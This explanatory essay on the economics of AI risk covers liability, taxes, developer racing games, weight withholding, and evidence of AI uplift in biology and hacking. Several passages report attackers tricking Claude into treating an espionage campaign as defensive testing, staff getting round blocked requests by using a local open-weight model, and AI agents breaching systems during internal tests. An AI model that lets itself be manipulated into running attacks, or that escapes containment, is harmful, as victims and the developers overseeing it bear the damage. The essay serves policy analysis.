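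Liability also fails when nobody can find the person who misused the model. If a customer carries out an attack using a model hosted on the developer's servers, the developer's records may identify the account. Tse and colleagues point out that once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer monitor use or trace misuse to its source. The victim could sue the developer instead, but would first have to work out which model the attacker had used. The developer could then argue that another model would have served the attacker just as well.

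If victims can trace only a tenth of the harm to the developer, *χ* is 10 per cent even for a company rich enough to pay in full, which is below the 25 per cent needed in this example. For the company with $2 billion, *χ* falls to 0.4 per cent.

A tax at the time of release avoids both problems because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. However, a government can tax only developers within its jurisdiction, and a foreign company that publishes its weights abroad may pay nothing.

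Developers can also restrict models too much. Commey notes that a company selling access keeps its subscription revenue and its customers' dependence whether or not restricting the model makes anyone safer. It has little reason to consider what defenders lose when they can't get the model. Other companies may release open models too readily, because an open model can undercut a competitor's product or become an industry standard. A developer's preference is therefore poor evidence of which policy is best for everyone else.

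### Two developers and a shared risk

A developer with a rival also has to consider what the rival will do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models this as a simple game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1, and each project does expected damage of *r* to both developers. If the risks add up, two projects do expected damage of 2*r* to each developer. The table shows what one developer receives.

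| | *r* = 1/4, risks add up | *r* = 3/4, risks add up | *r* = 3/2, risks add up | *r* = 3/2, risks don't add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer starts | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Only the rival starts | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 | −3/2 |
| Both start | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 | −1/2 |

When the risks add together, starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and extra damage of *r*, whatever its rival does, so it starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, each suffers damage of 2*r*, so both would be better off if neither started when *r* is above 1/2. When *r* is between 1/2 and 1, such as 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each has a reason to start even though both would prefer that neither did.

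A promise is not enough in that case, because each developer gains by breaking it. Policy has to change the payoffs, through an enforceable limit or a charge. Charging each developer for the damage it does to the other would work. At *r* = 3/4, the charge of 3/4 exceeds the gain of 1/4 from starting, so neither starts. At *r* = 1/4, the charge is only 1/4 and the gain is 3/4, so both start and both benefit.

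At *r* = 3/2 with risks that add up, starting hurts a developer more than it helps, whatever its rival does. A developer that knows this will hold back without a penalty, so the most useful policy is to find out how large the risk is and convince developers of it. Disagreement about *r* is dangerous because the more optimistic developer can expose both to the risk. If one believes *r* is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2, only the first starts.

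The risks might not add up. It might be that every such project would end in disaster or that none would, with nobody knowing which, so a second project would add no danger. With *r* at 3/2, each side then does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but to start if its rival has already started, since the danger is already there. Restraint by both and racing by both are therefore each stable.

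Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and a single candle could burn the house down. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. He thinks people could end up in this absurd position out of habit, if they got used to small, safe candles and later could buy only large ones.

Charging each developer for the extra damage it causes would not stop a race of this kind, because a second project adds no damage. Each developer instead needs assurance that the other is holding back. Once both have it, neither gains by starting, so an agreement between them needs less enforcement than it would in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Verification would still matter, because a developer that wrongly believed its rival had started would start too.

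Conitzer expects the truth to lie between these extremes. If *r* is 3/2, racing stays stable as long as the second project adds less than two thirds as much risk as the first. Two projects with independent 10 per cent chances of disaster have a combined chance of 19 per cent, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. Two projects that use the same flawed method might fail for the same reason, in which case the second adds little risk.

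The game leaves out everyone except the two developers. A race that benefits both developers at *r* = 1/4 could still be bad for the public. The game also assumes that people can estimate *r*, but Conitzer thinks we don't yet understand the risks well enough to call recursive self-improvement safe.

### Why rivals go faster than a common rule would allow

Developers in Conitzer's model choose only whether to start. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) examines how fast they would go. He models three laboratories between the stage when AI automates machine-learning engineering and the stage when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to devote to making models more capable. Reaching the later stage sooner improves a laboratory's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory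 destroys the future profits of all three.

Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least

*Nd* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *d* is how much they discount profits for each month of delay, *k* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's total future value. Gan sets these at 3, 0.25 per cent, 7.5 per cent and one half, which gives about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule that binds all three, the threshold is only *d*, or 0.25 per cent.

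Racing raises the threshold for two reasons. First, each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 per cent. Second, competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, because a laboratory that speeds up takes part of its rivals' chance of winning. This benefits the laboratory but not the industry.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
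|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The second row shows what a tax might achieve if it made each laboratory take into account the full hazard it imposes on the industry. The tax would more than halve the risk, but the risk would still be far higher than under the common rule because the laboratories would still compete for the prize. To close that gap, governments would have to set a larger tax or limit speed directly.

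Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory alone adopts the rule's 0.06 per cent, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound every laboratory. Audits also have a limited effect if, like the White House accord, they do not restrict speed. When Gan raises the share of compute that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the laboratories respond by racing harder, and the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent.

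Full sharing would remove the contest between laboratories, because none could get ahead if all of them published their findings immediately. Research by any laboratory would also bring all of them closer to the danger, so each would take the whole hazard into account. In Gan's model, they then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, so part of the contest remains. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out of this model. Sharing only among domestic laboratories would avoid openly informing those rivals, but many more people would know secrets they could leak.

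None of this measures how fast real laboratories are racing. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and chooses the strength of the contest to produce that share. The contest's large role is therefore partly a result of his assumptions.

The result also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figures are 69 and 20 per cent respectively.

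The common rule maximises only the laboratories' combined payoff, so it is also not the best policy for society. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe, which would favour going slower, and the benefits customers get from better models, which could favour going faster.

### Whom withholding delays

A developer that keeps its weights private delays both attackers and defenders. Commey argues that the security value of withholding depends on who can find a substitute sooner. In his illustrative starting values, well-resourced attackers take 1.05 years on average to find one, and defenders take 1.43. After one year of withholding, 61 per cent of these attackers would have an adequate substitute, compared with 50 per cent of defenders, so withholding would have favoured these attackers over defenders.

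Withholding AI capabilities gives defenders an advantage only if it delays attackers more than defenders. The Hugging Face breach shows how restrictions can slow defenders. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safeguards blocked their requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines to go through more than 17,000 recorded events.

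But publishing a model also helps opportunists who could not have stolen or built one. They have almost no substitute, so they gain nearly the full capability. Publication can therefore do more harm than good even when sophisticated attackers would soon have had a substitute. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still deter some opportunists.

A developer can instead give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. If *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish installing their protections, *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute and *τ* the number of years before publication, the chance that defenders finish first is

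*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

How quickly defenders use a head start matters much more than how long it lasts. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and a longer one would barely help. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same head start succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

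Commey compares four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards does best in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31.3 per cent, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18.3 per cent, and publishing with few restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. With a wider range of assumptions, developer control does best in 32.3 per cent of combinations, almost as often as publication with safeguards. The comparison is more useful for showing what to measure than for choosing a policy.

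### What people have done with AI so far

A single act of misuse could do the most damage in biology, but the best experiment found that AI helped only modestly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that model how someone might build a virus from its known genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the safety filters that normally screen such requests.

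Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though chance could explain the difference. They also got further through most procedures. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

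So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the main tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The models were also from mid-2025. On the other hand, a real attack would be harder than the trial, which gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials secretly.

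AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite safeguards. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments. But neither paper measures how many people would try to build a weapon, and AI could increase the danger by encouraging more to try.

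*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported hacking attacks since January 2023 in which people used AI or credibly may have done so. AI use is confirmed in 146 of them. AI ran 25 of the attacks on its own and 67 with some human direction, and it assisted a person in the other 197. There were 80 attacks in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November, but the list includes only attacks that somebody noticed and published, so some of the increase could come from closer attention.

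The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tricked Claude into treating their work as defensive testing. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, according to Paul Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reported that the group targeted about 30 organisations and breached some of them. Anthropic could ban the accounts because the attackers were using its service.

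By late 2026 criminals were using tools that no single company controls. The FBI warned in November that they had been attacking organisations with ARTEX, an open-source AI hacking tool, since at least August. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) describes a case in which AI turned a newly released software patch into a working attack with no human involvement. In another operation, 44 AI agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Researchers did not identify the models behind those agents. In the wider list, reports name no model for 170 of the 289 attacks, and a victim in such a case would not know which developer to sue.

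Attack counts do not measure how much damage AI added. Reuters surveyed 16 technology, insurance and security companies about October 2026, and most had seen attacks rise by 30 to 100 per cent compared with a year earlier or with other months of 2026. But LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) reports that Rapid7 saw attacks rise by 41 per cent with no rise in critical incidents, while Sophos and Huntress had no more cases than a year before. The article also mentions that hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that month, but does not show what AI contributed. Including or excluding that one theft would greatly change an estimate of the year's losses.

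Some of the harm falls on people the attackers never targeted. When attacks take up all the available experts, other victims wait longer for help. On 29 October the Israeli security firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the whole first half of the year, because its teams were already at their limit.

### Harm that nobody intended

AI agents caused the 2026 breaches during tests, including the one at Hugging Face, though no user intended harm. Counting these breaches as misuse would suggest that better checks on customers could have prevented them.

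Liability suits such accidents better than it suits misuse of a copied model. Once investigators trace the agents, they know which company is responsible, and that company controlled the test. It can usually pay for the damage from a limited breach. Liability would work much less well for a disaster on the scale Amodei fears, because few developers could pay for the damage.

The Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, so a tax on releases would not have covered it. A charge meant to cover such accidents would have to apply to training, testing and internal use. The charge should also fall when a company improves its containment, or the company would gain nothing from the improvement.

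### What would settle the size of the cost

The external cost of AI-aided crime is the harm that AI adds, which may be much less than the total harm from attacks that used it. If such attacks cost victims $10 billion and the attackers would have done $7 billion of damage without AI, the added cost is $3 billion. Investigators could estimate this by studying a random sample of intrusions, including unpublished ones. For each, they would record the loss, the part AI played and whether the attacker had the skill to carry out the attack without it. Insurers could supply many of the cases from their claims.

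Commey lists measurements that would show whom a release helps. They include how long attackers and defenders take to get a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would be able to act only if the release were public. Developers could also record how often their safeguards block legitimate security work and how long it takes to get an exception.

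For biology, someone could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models and more people. If the success rate without AI were the same as in their trial, the new one would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The expected cost of a catastrophe is much harder to measure, because a short record without one is weak evidence of safety. Even if the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 53 per cent, the chance of four years without one would be about 5 per cent. Near misses, tests of what models and agents can do, and trials of how well developers contain them could narrow the range of plausible estimates. Until they do, any tax or insurance requirement for catastrophic harm will depend heavily on experts' judgement.
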